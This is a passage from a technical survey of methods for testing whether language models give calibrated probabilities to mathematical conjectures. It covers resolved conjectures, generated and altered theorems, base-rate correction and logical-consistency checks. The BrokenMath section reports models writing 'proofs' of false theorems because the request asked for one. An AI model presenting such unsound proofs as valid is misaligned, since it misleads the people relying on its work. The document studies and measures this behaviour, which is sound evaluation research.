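Experts were right where they were nearly unanimous, but wrong about unitary synthesis. Of the two conjectures they were unsure about, one turned out true and the other false, so a credence of 50% in each would have looked calibrated. But four problems are far too few to support a conclusion, and three of the four descriptions of expert opinion were written after the answers were known, when people tend to remember their doubts more favorably.

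Other long-standing conjectures were disproved in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In July Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 and says that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. These cases show that a conjecture can be false even after decades of failed attempts to refute it. But measuring how often experts are wrong at a given level of confidence would require a list of what they believed about all the resolved problems, including the many that turned out as expected and so drew little comment. *Guess Which Way?* counts the four colour theorem among many famous problems whose answers people guessed correctly in advance.

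### Scores for models' credences

The 2026 collections of resolved conjectures would make a good test for language models, but none of the three includes a model's probability that a conjecture is true. Adamczewski required models to submit a proof or a disproof. Jenne and colleagues asked for a verdict of proof, counterexample or unresolved. OpenAI's release consists of papers and formal proofs. A smaller study may have scored models' probabilities.

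The closest thing to a score is a comparison of solvability ratings with outcomes. A GPT model had rated each conjecture in the OpenConjecture dataset, from which the random sample came, on how viable it was as a target for a near-term solution. The conjectures that the solvers later proved had an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal. Khaitan and colleagues scored explicit probabilities, but these were also for whether a model would resolve a conjecture, not whether the conjecture was true.

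The missing experiment would not be hard to run with OpenConjecture, which held 1,924 conjectures after filtering in June 2026 and grows every week. An evaluator could take a model trained on data from before February, switch off its web search, and record its credence in every conjecture and in a reworded negation of each. A different group of models would start trying to resolve the conjectures only after that. At the rate seen in the sample of 200, they would produce a proposed proof or counterexample for about 1,200 of them. The computing costs would be small, since the median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round. The main expense would be having specialists read the 1,200 results and decide whether each counterexample refutes the intended conjecture.

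## Testing on generated conjectures with obtainable answers

An evaluator who can't wait for mathematicians to settle their own conjectures can test a model on *generated conjectures*, which are statements that a program produces and whose truth values are known or can be computed later. Generators are useful mainly because they can supply the hundreds or thousands of independent claims needed to check credences near certainty. A model can't have memorised the answers if nobody had written the statements down before. The evaluator also controls the topic, the difficulty and the share of true statements.

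### Altered theorems

One method is to change a theorem and determine whether the result still holds. Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, do this without a language model. They start from axioms in TPTP, a standard library for theorem-proving programs, and run a prover called E, which derives consequences without a target theorem until it reaches a time limit. A second program selects the most interesting consequences, using measures such as how rarely their concepts occur together in the axioms. For each selected theorem, they trace the derivation back a set number of steps to find lemmas that together imply it. They then add, remove or replace a few lemmas and use another prover, Vampire, to determine whether the edited set still implies the theorem.

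Because Vampire labels each item after the edit, the same kinds of edit yield both true and false items. Adding a lemma never makes a true implication false, and removing one does so only if the remaining premises don't imply the conclusion. If Vampire reaches its time limit without an answer, the implication may still hold, so a calibration test should leave the item unlabelled.

Quesnel and Sileo generated 3,000 problems of this kind and two related kinds and gave them to three sizes of GPT-5. Scores fell as the proofs got deeper. The researchers recorded how often the answers were right and did not ask for probabilities.

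Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used more natural mathematics in *BrokenMath*. They collected over 600 problems with solutions from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn each problem into a plausible but false theorem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then polished the results and discarded the poor ones, which left 501. One original problem asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero solution exists, although none does.

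Petrov and colleagues asked eleven models to prove the false theorems. GPT-5 did best, producing a "proof" for 28.5% of them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.1%. These rates are weak evidence of the models' credences, because a model may supply a proof on request even if it would doubt the statement when asked neutrally. The researchers tested this with a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, which had "proved" 55.5% of the false theorems. When they asked it to prove the negations instead, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time, so its answers depended much more on the request than on any view about the mathematics.

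They also had two models state their confidence in each of 16 answers, to see whether picking the most or least confident answer would reduce the false proofs. The largest drop was 6.4 percentage points. They didn't compare the stated confidence with how often the answers were right.

### Corrupted results from recent papers

Competition problems are much easier than research conjectures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark that takes its statements from new mathematics papers every month. In the early editions, Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a true statement from a paper's abstract and wrote a version that contradicts it. Of about 300 candidates a month, around 50 passed automatic filters and human review.

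Some alterations are much harder to detect than others. One theorem is that graphs of a certain type are exactly those in which every vertex has an even number of neighbours and the number of matchings (sets of edges that share no endpoints) is odd. The altered version replaces "matchings" with "perfect matchings", which must cover every vertex. A cycle of four vertices is a counterexample, which almost all models found. Another altered statement is that two principles of set theory are equivalent in every dimension from two upwards. They are equivalent in dimension two but not in dimension three, and every model missed the error.

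The standard test again asks for a proof, but for the 56 problems in the March edition, the researchers also asked three models to judge whether each statement was true or false, in both its original and altered versions.

| Model | True statements judged true | False statements judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 60.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.4% | 49.1% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 41.1% |

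All three accepted statements too readily. Gemini judged about 60% of them true when half were. Newer models are far better, at least at holding back false proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to prove 53 true statements from the September edition and their 53 false counterparts, twice each:

| Response | True statements | False statements | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 | 97% |
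| Admits an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 | 41% |
| Rejects the statement | 2 | 55 | 4% |

The type of response works as a crude three-level forecast, and the two confident levels are very informative. But 83 of the 212 responses are in the middle row, where a stated probability would be most useful, and the benchmark doesn't require one. The four wrong verdicts are also weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because they all concern the same question and rely on a 1996 theorem that the source paper had just refuted.

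The benchmark's main score can't measure calibration because every statement it covers is false. A response earns full marks for rejecting the statement and two thirds of the marks for admitting failure, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

There are also fewer research-level statements than the promised thousands. BrokenArXiv gathered 415 from February to October 2026, and an edition of its sister benchmark, which uses the same process, costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human review. The monthly schedule does seem to prevent memorisation, since Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model nearly always scores about the same on editions from before and after its release.

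### Questions that a larger computation settles

An evaluator can test a predictor without relying on papers or provers by asking about a finite computation that the predictor has no time to run. Programs that look for inequalities between properties of graphs already produce suitable statements. The first well-known program of this kind, Graffiti, dates from 1984 and checked candidate inequalities against a database of known graphs, according to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023).

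Suppose a similar program lists inequalities that hold for all 996 connected graphs with up to seven vertices. For each inequality, the predictor gives a credence that it also holds for all connected graphs with eight, nine or ten vertices. The evaluator records the credences and then checks each inequality against the roughly 12 million connected graphs of those sizes. Every inequality gets an answer, so all of them can be scored, and the share that hold at those sizes is known exactly.

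However, each claim covers cases only up to a fixed limit. An inequality that holds for graphs with up to ten vertices can fail at thirty, and the integer-sequence conjecture whose first counterexample is 550,172 would pass any check up to half a million. A good score therefore supports the predictor's credences in bounded claims, but not necessarily in the general conjectures, which may be true much less often.

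Some general versions of conjectures made by computer programs remain unresolved. The program Graffiti's conjectures inspired a large literature, according to *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024). TxGraffiti, a program in the same tradition, has been running since 2016. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) presents four of TxGraffiti's conjectures that hold on hundreds of graphs but that nobody has proved or refuted.

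The Ramanujan Machine generates conjectured formulas that express constants such as π² as continued fractions, and *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) labelled some of them "new and unproven". *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* (2022) reports that a computer can prove several of them with "virtually no effort". In *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine*, Yamamoto (2024) derived 31 formulas from a single theorem and proved seven more by another method. Because those 31 follow from one theorem, they provide little more evidence about a predictor's calibration than a single claim would. A formula that agrees with a constant to dozens of digits is also almost certainly true, so a set of such formulas would test the predictor only at credences near 1.

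People ran these projects to find theorems and had no reason to score anyone's credences. The graph experiment would need only a list of inequalities and some computer time.

### Conjectures from a program, answers from a prover

Language models can propose conjectures in any area that a proof checker covers. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and asked for similar theorems. It wrote 12,289 statements, of which 10,950 were valid Lean and 4,130 were new. A standard automatic proof method failed on 3,776 of those. Onda and colleagues point out that such a failure doesn't show whether a statement is false or just harder to prove. *MathlibLemma* (2026) presents a similar set of 4,028 statements. Seven models together proved 37% of them, and no single model proved more than about 19%.

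Other systems generate conjectures to train a prover. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, which starts with only the axioms of a field such as arithmetic, proposes 200 conjectures at a time and searches for proofs. In the first batch, it proved only 10–20%. The rest were false, or the search ran out of time. Minimo can still learn from these failures. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo keeps the new true statement and its proof. Each round of searches yields hundreds of these.

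The Self-play Theorem Prover (*STP*, Dong and Ma, 2025) uses one language model both to propose conjectures and to prove them. The model is given a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement as its conjecture, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes. Training rewards conjectures that the prover can only just prove. The system proved 28.5% of a standard set of Lean problems, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier method.

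These four projects look only for proofs, so every statement they settle is true. Like Epoch AI's collection of open problems, they therefore can't expose overconfidence. A calibration test needs a system that can both prove and disprove statements, such as AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, which gave 80 million statements for training. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, much as Adamczewski later asked models to do with the sequence conjectures. A mistranslated problem does no harm in this kind of test if the predictor sees the Lean statement, because the score depends only on whether that statement is true.

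### Which tests recorded probabilities

| Study | Source of the answers | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Quesnel and Sileo | an automatic prover | accuracy |
| Petrov and colleagues | solutions and expert review | false proofs; confidence, used only to choose answers |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | the source papers | type of response; accuracy on true/false questions |
| Onda and colleagues, Poesia and colleagues, Dong and Ma | formal proofs | statements proved |

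None of these studies scored a model's probability that a statement is true. The nearest thing is a test in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof tasks from theoretical computer science. Each model states its confidence while writing a proof, and a verifier then accepts or rejects the proof. With $c_b$ for the average confidence in a band and $a_b$ for the share of proofs accepted, the error is

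$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(a_b-c_b)^2}.$$

This is the expected calibration error with squared gaps, so one large gap raises it more than several small ones. But the confidence is about one particular proof, and a bad proof of a true theorem counts as a failure. This confidence can therefore be low for a claim that is almost certainly true, as can the chances of resolution that Khaitan and colleagues scored.

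Filling the gap would take little work, because the March edition of BrokenArXiv has 112 statements with known answers, and an evaluator could ask any current model for a probability on each. It would be harder to decide what the result implies for claims that didn't come from a generator.

### The base-rate correction

Test makers like to balance true and false statements, but the target claims may be true much less often. Suppose a predictor is calibrated on 1,000 generated statements, half of them true, and uses only the credences 0.8 and 0.2. It then assesses 1,000 new statements, only 200 of them true. If the evidence is as informative as before, the predictor again gives 0.8 to 80% of the true statements and to 20% of the false ones.

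| Credence | True, balanced set | False, balanced set | True, new set | False, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 40 | 640 |

In the new set, half of the statements given a credence of 0.8 are true, as are about 6% of those given 0.2. The predictor's ECE rises from 0 to 0.19, but it distinguishes true statements from false ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.80 on both sets. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) makes the same point about the best possible classifier, which is calibrated on the data it was built for but needs a correction when the base rate changes.

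The correction follows from Bayes' theorem and is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a statement is true equal the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Dividing by the old base-rate odds leaves the strength of the evidence, and multiplying by the new ones gives the right answer for the new set. If $b$ is the old base rate, $b'$ the new one and $p$ the stated credence, the corrected credence $p'$ satisfies

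$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)} .$$

If $p=0.8$, the odds are 4. The old base-rate odds are 1 and the new ones are 1/4, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the right credence is 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for any number of categories. If only 20% of statements are true, the correction for GPT-6.1 Sol lowers the probability that a statement is true from 97% to 90% after a claimed proof, and from 41% to 15% after an incomplete one.

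An error in the new base rate carries through to every corrected credence. If the true base-rate odds are twice as high as assumed, the right answer in the example is 0.67 instead of 0.5. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that errors in the original credences also persist, keeping the same size in log odds, though they may grow or shrink as probabilities. If the predictor gives 0.8 on the balanced set where 0.7 would be right, it is off by 10 percentage points. After the correction to a base rate of 20%, it gives 0.5 where 0.37 would be right, so the error grows to 13 points.

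The evaluator also has to know which base rate the predictor assumed. If a model was told that most of the new statements are false, it may already have lowered its credences, and applying the formula would then correct for the base rate twice.

Nobody knows the base rate $b'$ for unresolved claims, but one can in principle estimate it from the credences alone. If the evidence is equally informative, the share of new statements with a credence of 0.8 must be $0.8b' + 0.2(1-b')$. In the example, that share is 32%, so $b'=0.2$.

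This correction assumes *label shift*, meaning that true statements get the same mix of credences in both sets, and so do false ones. That assumption probably fails for conjectures. Suppose half of the new statements are true, as in the balanced set, but the true ones are harder to recognise, so that only 60% of them get a credence of 0.8. The share of all new statements at 0.8 is then 40%, and the estimated base rate is 33% instead of 50%. The formula lowers 0.8 to 0.67, which is further from the correct value of 0.75 than the original credence was.

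*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check. Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a different AUROC on the new set rules label shift out. In the failed example, it drops from 0.80 to 0.70. But calculating the AUROC requires resolved statements from the new set, and an equal AUROC doesn't prove that the assumption holds. An evaluator can also generate several sets of different difficulty, apply the correction from one to another, and measure the remaining errors.

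### Traces of the alteration

A predictor can do well on altered theorems without doing any mathematics if the alterations follow recognizable patterns. Petrov and colleagues noticed three common ones in their own set: a wrong final answer, a request for a counterexample that doesn't exist, and a reversed property, such as a winning strategy for a losing position. A model that learned to spot these patterns would look well calibrated on the test, but they wouldn't help it judge a real conjecture.

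One experiment suggests that the wording of true/false questions may reveal their answers, but it doesn't settle the matter. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on almost 6,000 questions generated from older papers. Its accuracy improved by 10.6 percentage points on the true/false version of BrokenArXiv, but by only 2.8 points on questions that ask for an exact answer. The model may have learned to recognise altered statements, or it may only have stopped accepting every statement. A direct check would be to train a simple classifier on the wording alone. If it beats the base rate, the wording contains clues to the answers.

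The best protection is to edit first and label afterwards, as Quesnel and Sileo do. Where that isn't possible, the same model should also rewrite the true statements, so that its style doesn't distinguish the two groups. Since August 2026, BrokenArXiv has used false claims from mathematicians, such as conjectures that a new paper disproves. This removes the marks of artificial editing but leaves a subtler clue, because the true counterpart of a refuted claim about all objects is a claim that an exception exists. A statement's grammatical form may therefore predict the answer. Conjectures that new papers prove would be better counterparts.

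### Statements beyond the prover's reach

A test that relies on a prover covers only the conjectures the prover can prove or refute, and predictors do worse on the rest. On the proof problems in BrokenMath, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. If the prover is no stronger than the predictor, the test will therefore miss many errors.

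One remedy is a large gap in ability between the predictor and whatever supplies the answers. No single model proved more than about 19% of the statements in MathlibLemma, but all of them together proved 37%, so each model failed to prove over 700 statements that another model proved. These statements are all true, so a test would also need false statements of similar difficulty. Another remedy is to generate statements by deriving them, as E and Minimo both do. The proof is then already available, even when finding it from the statement alone would be very hard.

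Minimo makes its generated statements harder mostly by making them longer. The hardest theorem it proved about groups is that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, where $e$ is the identity element, then $e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, which no mathematician would conjecture. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's fixed library, since it can't build new definitions and lemmas on top of earlier ones, as a better generator would.

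Sets of hard problems are also prone to errors. When Dekoninck and colleagues selected competition problems that no model could solve, closer checking showed that half of their 24 late-stage candidates were flawed. In BrokenMath, a second reviewer found that one of 100 statements altered to be false might be true. Tests of credences near certainty therefore need machine-checked answers, as they do with resolved conjectures.

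The choice of generator can affect difficulty even when nobody intends it to. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each write 65 exact-answer questions from the same month's papers, without human review. Four solvers ranked in the same order on all three sets, but Gemini 4 Argon got 76% right on the questions by GPT-6.1 Sol and 52% on the questions it wrote itself. Changing the generator may therefore change calibration scores without changing the ranking of solvers, because calibration depends on how often answers are actually correct. An evaluator should use several generators and report the scores for each separately.

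### Undecided statements

Scores usually leave out statements the prover can't settle. In MathlibLemma, 37% of the statements are known to be true and the rest are undecided, so the share of true statements could be between 37% and 100%. For Minimo's first batch, the lower bound is 10–20%. Dropping the undecided statements would put the share at 100% in both cases.

A generator can avoid the problem by staying within families of conjectures that an algorithm can always decide. One family consists of claims about graphs with up to ten vertices. Another consists of statements about the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers over the reals. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all of these. Both families leave out most of what mathematicians conjecture about, and the procedures can be extremely slow.

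For richer statements, the evaluator should record a credence in every item before the prover starts, put equal effort into proving and disproving each one, and report the undecided items along with the score. Raising the prover's budget in steps and scoring each newly settled group separately also helps. If, among statements with a credence of 0.8, 80% of those settled at one dollar per attempt are true, compared with 72% of those newly settled at ten dollars and 65% of those newly settled at a hundred, the ones still undecided are probably true even less often. A constant rate would be more reassuring, though the next group could still differ.

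## Checks of logical consistency that need no answers

Every score described so far leaves out the claims that nobody can settle, and these may include every conjecture an alignment scheme depends on. An evaluator can still ask a predictor about several logically related claims and check whether its credences are consistent. This doesn't require knowing which claims are true, so the evaluator can test the predictor on the target claims themselves, without a reference class.

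Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking for logical consistency when no human is good enough to mark a model's answers. If the answers break a logical rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations of the original and the transformed board differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Much like the truth value of a conjecture, the value of a chess position is fixed, but the engine lacks the time to compute it. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

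### Which claims to compare

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten checks for forecasts of events. The main ones carry over to conjectures:

| Claims | What coherence requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | The credences add up to 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Two equivalent statements | The credences are equal | 0.7 for a conjecture about graphs, 0.5 for the same conjecture in terms of matrices |
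| A general conjecture and a special case | The general conjecture is no more probable | 0.7 for all graphs, 0.6 for planar graphs |
| Two claims and their conjunction | $P(A)+P(B)-1 \le P(A\text{ and }B) \le \min(P(A),P(B))$ | 0.9 and 0.8, but 0.6 for both together |
| A claim and some evidence | $P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)+P(A\mid \neg B)P(\neg B)$ | See the section on drift below |

The negation check works only for credences in truth, not for credences in provability, because a claim may be independent.

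### Betting without outcomes

A violation of any of these rules lets a bettor make a certain profit. Suppose a predictor gives 0.70 to a conjecture about all graphs and 0.60 to the same conjecture restricted to planar graphs (those one can draw without crossing lines). A bettor sells the predictor a share in the general conjecture for 70 cents and buys a share in the special case for 60 cents. Each share pays one dollar if its claim is true. The bettor has 10 cents in hand, and three things can be the case:

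| Truth | Bettor owes | Bettor receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only the special case true | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Both claims false | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The general conjecture can't be true while the special case is false, so the bettor gains at least 10 cents without ever learning the answer.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. In the example it is 5 cents, because the profit is spread over two one-dollar shares. The measure also equals the smallest change that would make the credences coherent, which here is the 0.05 needed to move each credence to 0.65.

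One study asked 15 language models for probabilities about stock returns, with each event in a separate session, and measured the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies among a model's answers. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. It was higher for questions that linked several days or several stocks, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

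How a credence is extracted also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 480 pairs of a statement and its negation from language and medical tasks. When Qwen3.8-27B's credence was read from its probability of "yes" as the next word, the sum of its two credences differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs it favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. When the model instead wrote out its probabilities, the average difference fell to 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, the difference was 0.064, about five times what the noise between repeated calls would explain.

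Profit per dollar treats an error of 0.1 near certainty like an error of 0.1 in the middle of the scale. Paleka and colleagues use a bettor whose gains follow the logarithmic score instead. For credences $p$ in a claim and $q$ in its negation, the guaranteed profit is then

$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

Under logarithmic scoring, credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation give a guaranteed profit of 0.010 to someone betting against them, while credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. The logarithmic version of the check is therefore better suited to the near-certain lemmas in a long argument.

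### Credences that drift predictably

Credences should also be coherent over time, so a predictor's current credence in a claim should equal its expected future credence. Suppose a predictor gives a conjecture 0.60 and an important special case 0.90. A proof of the special case would raise its credence in the conjecture to 0.80, and a refutation would lower it to 0. Its expected credence in the conjecture once the special case is settled is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, which is inconsistent with its current 0.60.

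A bettor can exploit this by trading before and after the news. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate that the bettor can be sure of taking at most $D/(1+D)$ of the predictor's wealth. For a yes-or-no claim, $D$ is the gap between the current and the expected credence. With a gap of 0.12, the bettor can take about 11%. They treat incoherence as a warning, not a conclusive judgment, because either credence could be the more accurate one.

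He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for drift in the course of a model's own reasoning. A second model reads off the credence $b$ at the start of the reasoning and the credence $b'$ at the end, and they fit the line

$$b'-b=\beta_0+M\,b+\text{error}.$$

If credences change only in response to new evidence or arguments, nobody can predict the change from the starting credence, so $M$ should be 0. $M$ was usually positive for the models tested on event forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of scientific papers. High credences tended to rise further relative to low ones, as if the models' reasoning reinforced their initial credences. Where answers were available, a higher $M$ went with less accurate forecasts. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments on simple synthetic data by Falck and colleagues, in which language models also failed to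 update as Bayesian reasoners would.

This test suits open conjectures because thinking time can take the place of new evidence. Suppose a predictor gives 80% to each of 500 conjectures after a minute of thought, and its credences in the same conjectures average 72% after an hour. The predictor couldn't have predicted which credences would fall, but its first credences should have matched the later average, so they were eight points too high by its own later judgment. The slope $M$ would miss a uniform eight-point fall, so the evaluator should also check the average change.

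### A lower bound on calibration error

Incoherent credences can't all be right, but showing that they are miscalibrated requires further argument. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) calculates how much miscalibration one can prove without seeing any outcome.

The simplest check compares a predictor's average credence in a set of conjectures with its average credence in their negations. Suppose both averages are 0.8 for a set of 1,000 conjectures. If a share $a$ of the conjectures is true, a share $1-a$ of the negations is true, so the averages are off by $|0.8-a|$ and $|0.8-(1-a)|$. These errors add up to at least 0.6 whatever $a$ is, so their mean is at least 0.3. For this fixed set of conjectures, the conclusion involves no sampling error and assumes neither exchangeability nor anything about which conjectures get resolved.

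A calibrated predictor's average credence equals the share of claims that are true, and these shares are always logically consistent with each other. Calibration therefore requires coherence on average, but not on each conjecture. For example, a predictor might give 1 to every true conjecture and 0 to every false one, but 0.5 to every negation. If half of the conjectures are true, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the credences in each conjecture and its negation add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Counting violated pairs would be a misleading way to measure this predictor's miscalibration.

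Kato's general bound again uses a bettor. For each item, the predictor gives credences $F_1,\dots,F_m$ to $m$ related claims, which carry fixed weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The bettor chooses a stake $u_i$ between −1 and 1 on each claim. Since nobody sees the outcome, the bettor counts the profit in the worst logically possible world $\ell$, where claim $i$ has the truth value $z_i^\ell$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\ell}\sum_i w_i u_i\,(F_i-z_i^{\ell})\Big]\;\le\;\text{calibration error}.$$

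A bettor's profit in the actual world is at least as high as in the worst one, and it can come only from gaps between credences and frequencies. Kato also proves that, if the predictor uses finitely many different answers, the best bettor's profit equals the smallest calibration error compatible with those answers and the logic, so no test without outcomes can prove a larger error.

What the bettor may look at when choosing a stake determines which kind of calibration the bound concerns. A constant stake tests only the averages. If the stake on each claim may depend on the credence in that claim, the bound applies to the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the kinds of question. If it may depend on all the credences for the item, the bound applies to a stricter standard, under which claims must come true at the stated rate even among items with the same full set of answers. Kato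 separates these standards with an example, which one can picture as four equal groups of conjectures:

| Group | Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Both columns average 0.5, so the averages don't prove any miscalibration. Suppose the credences of 0 and 1 are calibrated. Then every claim in group C is false and its negation true, although the predictor gave those negations only 0.75. In group D every negation is false, although the predictor gave it 0.25. The negations in half of the groups are off by 0.25, so the average error over both kinds of question is 1/16. Attributing the error to the direct answers instead doesn't reduce the total. The average distance of the pairs from coherence is 3/16, so an auditor who reported that as the ECE would be claiming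 three times as much error as the answers prove.

A small change in credences can cause a large change in the exact bound on ECE. In the earlier example, where the predictor always gives 0.5 to the negation, the bound is 0. If the predictor instead gives 0.499 to the negations of false conjectures and 0.501 to those of true ones, the bound rises above 0.25, because the two groups can now be told apart by their credences. Kato avoids this by limiting how quickly a stake may change as the credence changes. The resulting bound is smaller but stable, and it is positive whenever the exact one is.

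The preregistered study tested four predictors on two non-mathematical classification tasks, sorting news stories into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For each news story, Kato asked which topic applied and, for each topic, whether it applied and whether it did not. This gave 12 credences per news story, and each encyclopedia entry gave 47. Kato fixed the questions, sample sizes and betting rule in advance, and the bettor had to choose each stake before seeing the item.

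| Predictor | Proven calibration error, news | Proven calibration error, encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven bounds were positive, and under the study's assumptions the chance that any of them is too high is at most 5%. Jev missed the criterion for the main study in a pilot on the encyclopedia task. The items had known labels, which Kato used afterwards to estimate the actual calibration errors. Each bound was between about half and nine tenths of the estimated error. Constant stakes did nearly as well as the more elaborate ones, and their bounds turned positive sooner, so comparing averages would have found most of what the method found.

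For conjectures, an evaluator could start with the same easy comparison, for instance on those in the OpenConjecture dataset and their negations, without waiting for a prover. However, Kato proves that without assumptions about the other answers, a bound on a group of questions implies nothing about any particular one. If the credences in the claims and in their negations both average 0.8, the error may lie entirely in the credences for the negations, which no developer planned to use.

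### Coherent and wrong

Passing these checks proves much less than failing them, because a coherent predictor can still be badly calibrated. A predictor could give 0.95 to each of 100 logically unrelated conjectures, 0.05 to each negation, 0.9025 to the conjunction of any two, and so on. No bettor could make a sure profit against it, but if only 40 of the conjectures are true, its credences in them are 55 points too high. A predictor that gives each conjecture 0.05 can be just as coherent, and its credences would be 35 points too low. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A bound of zero means only that the predictor's answers don't refute calibration.

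Real verdicts on mathematical statements show the same blindness. In the true/false test that Dekoninck and colleagues ran on BrokenArXiv, each altered statement contradicts its original, so at most one of the two can be true. If a model accepts more than one per pair on average, some of its verdicts must be wrong, and the excess gives a minimum error rate without using the answers:

| Model | Originals accepted | Altered versions accepted | Minimum error rate from the averages | Actual error rate |
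|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 39.3% | 10% | 29% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.4% | 50.9% | 7% | 44% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 58.9% | 6% | 53% |

The minimum ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. It detects the tendency to accept too many statements, which is strongest in Gemini, but not Step 3.5 Flash's inability to distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

Across models, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. Paleka and colleagues found that the strength of the relationship depends on the check. Violations of the rule $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One reason may be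 that some checks are easier than others for an uninformed predictor to pass. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies seven of the ten checks, including negation, but fails the one on conditional probabilities.

These correlations are weak evidence about any single predictor. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and their forecasters date from 2024. The relationship could also disappear once developers train for coherence. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, the forecasts passed those checks more often but didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

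In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models against a simulated bettor. The bettor's guaranteed profit from negations fell by two orders of magnitude, but half of the runs ended in uninformative credences. Adding a calibration term to the training objective fixed this in the small models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, though, incoherence close to zero coincided with near-total confidence on most questions. Giving one claim a credence of 1 and its negation 0 is an easy way to make the two add up to 1.

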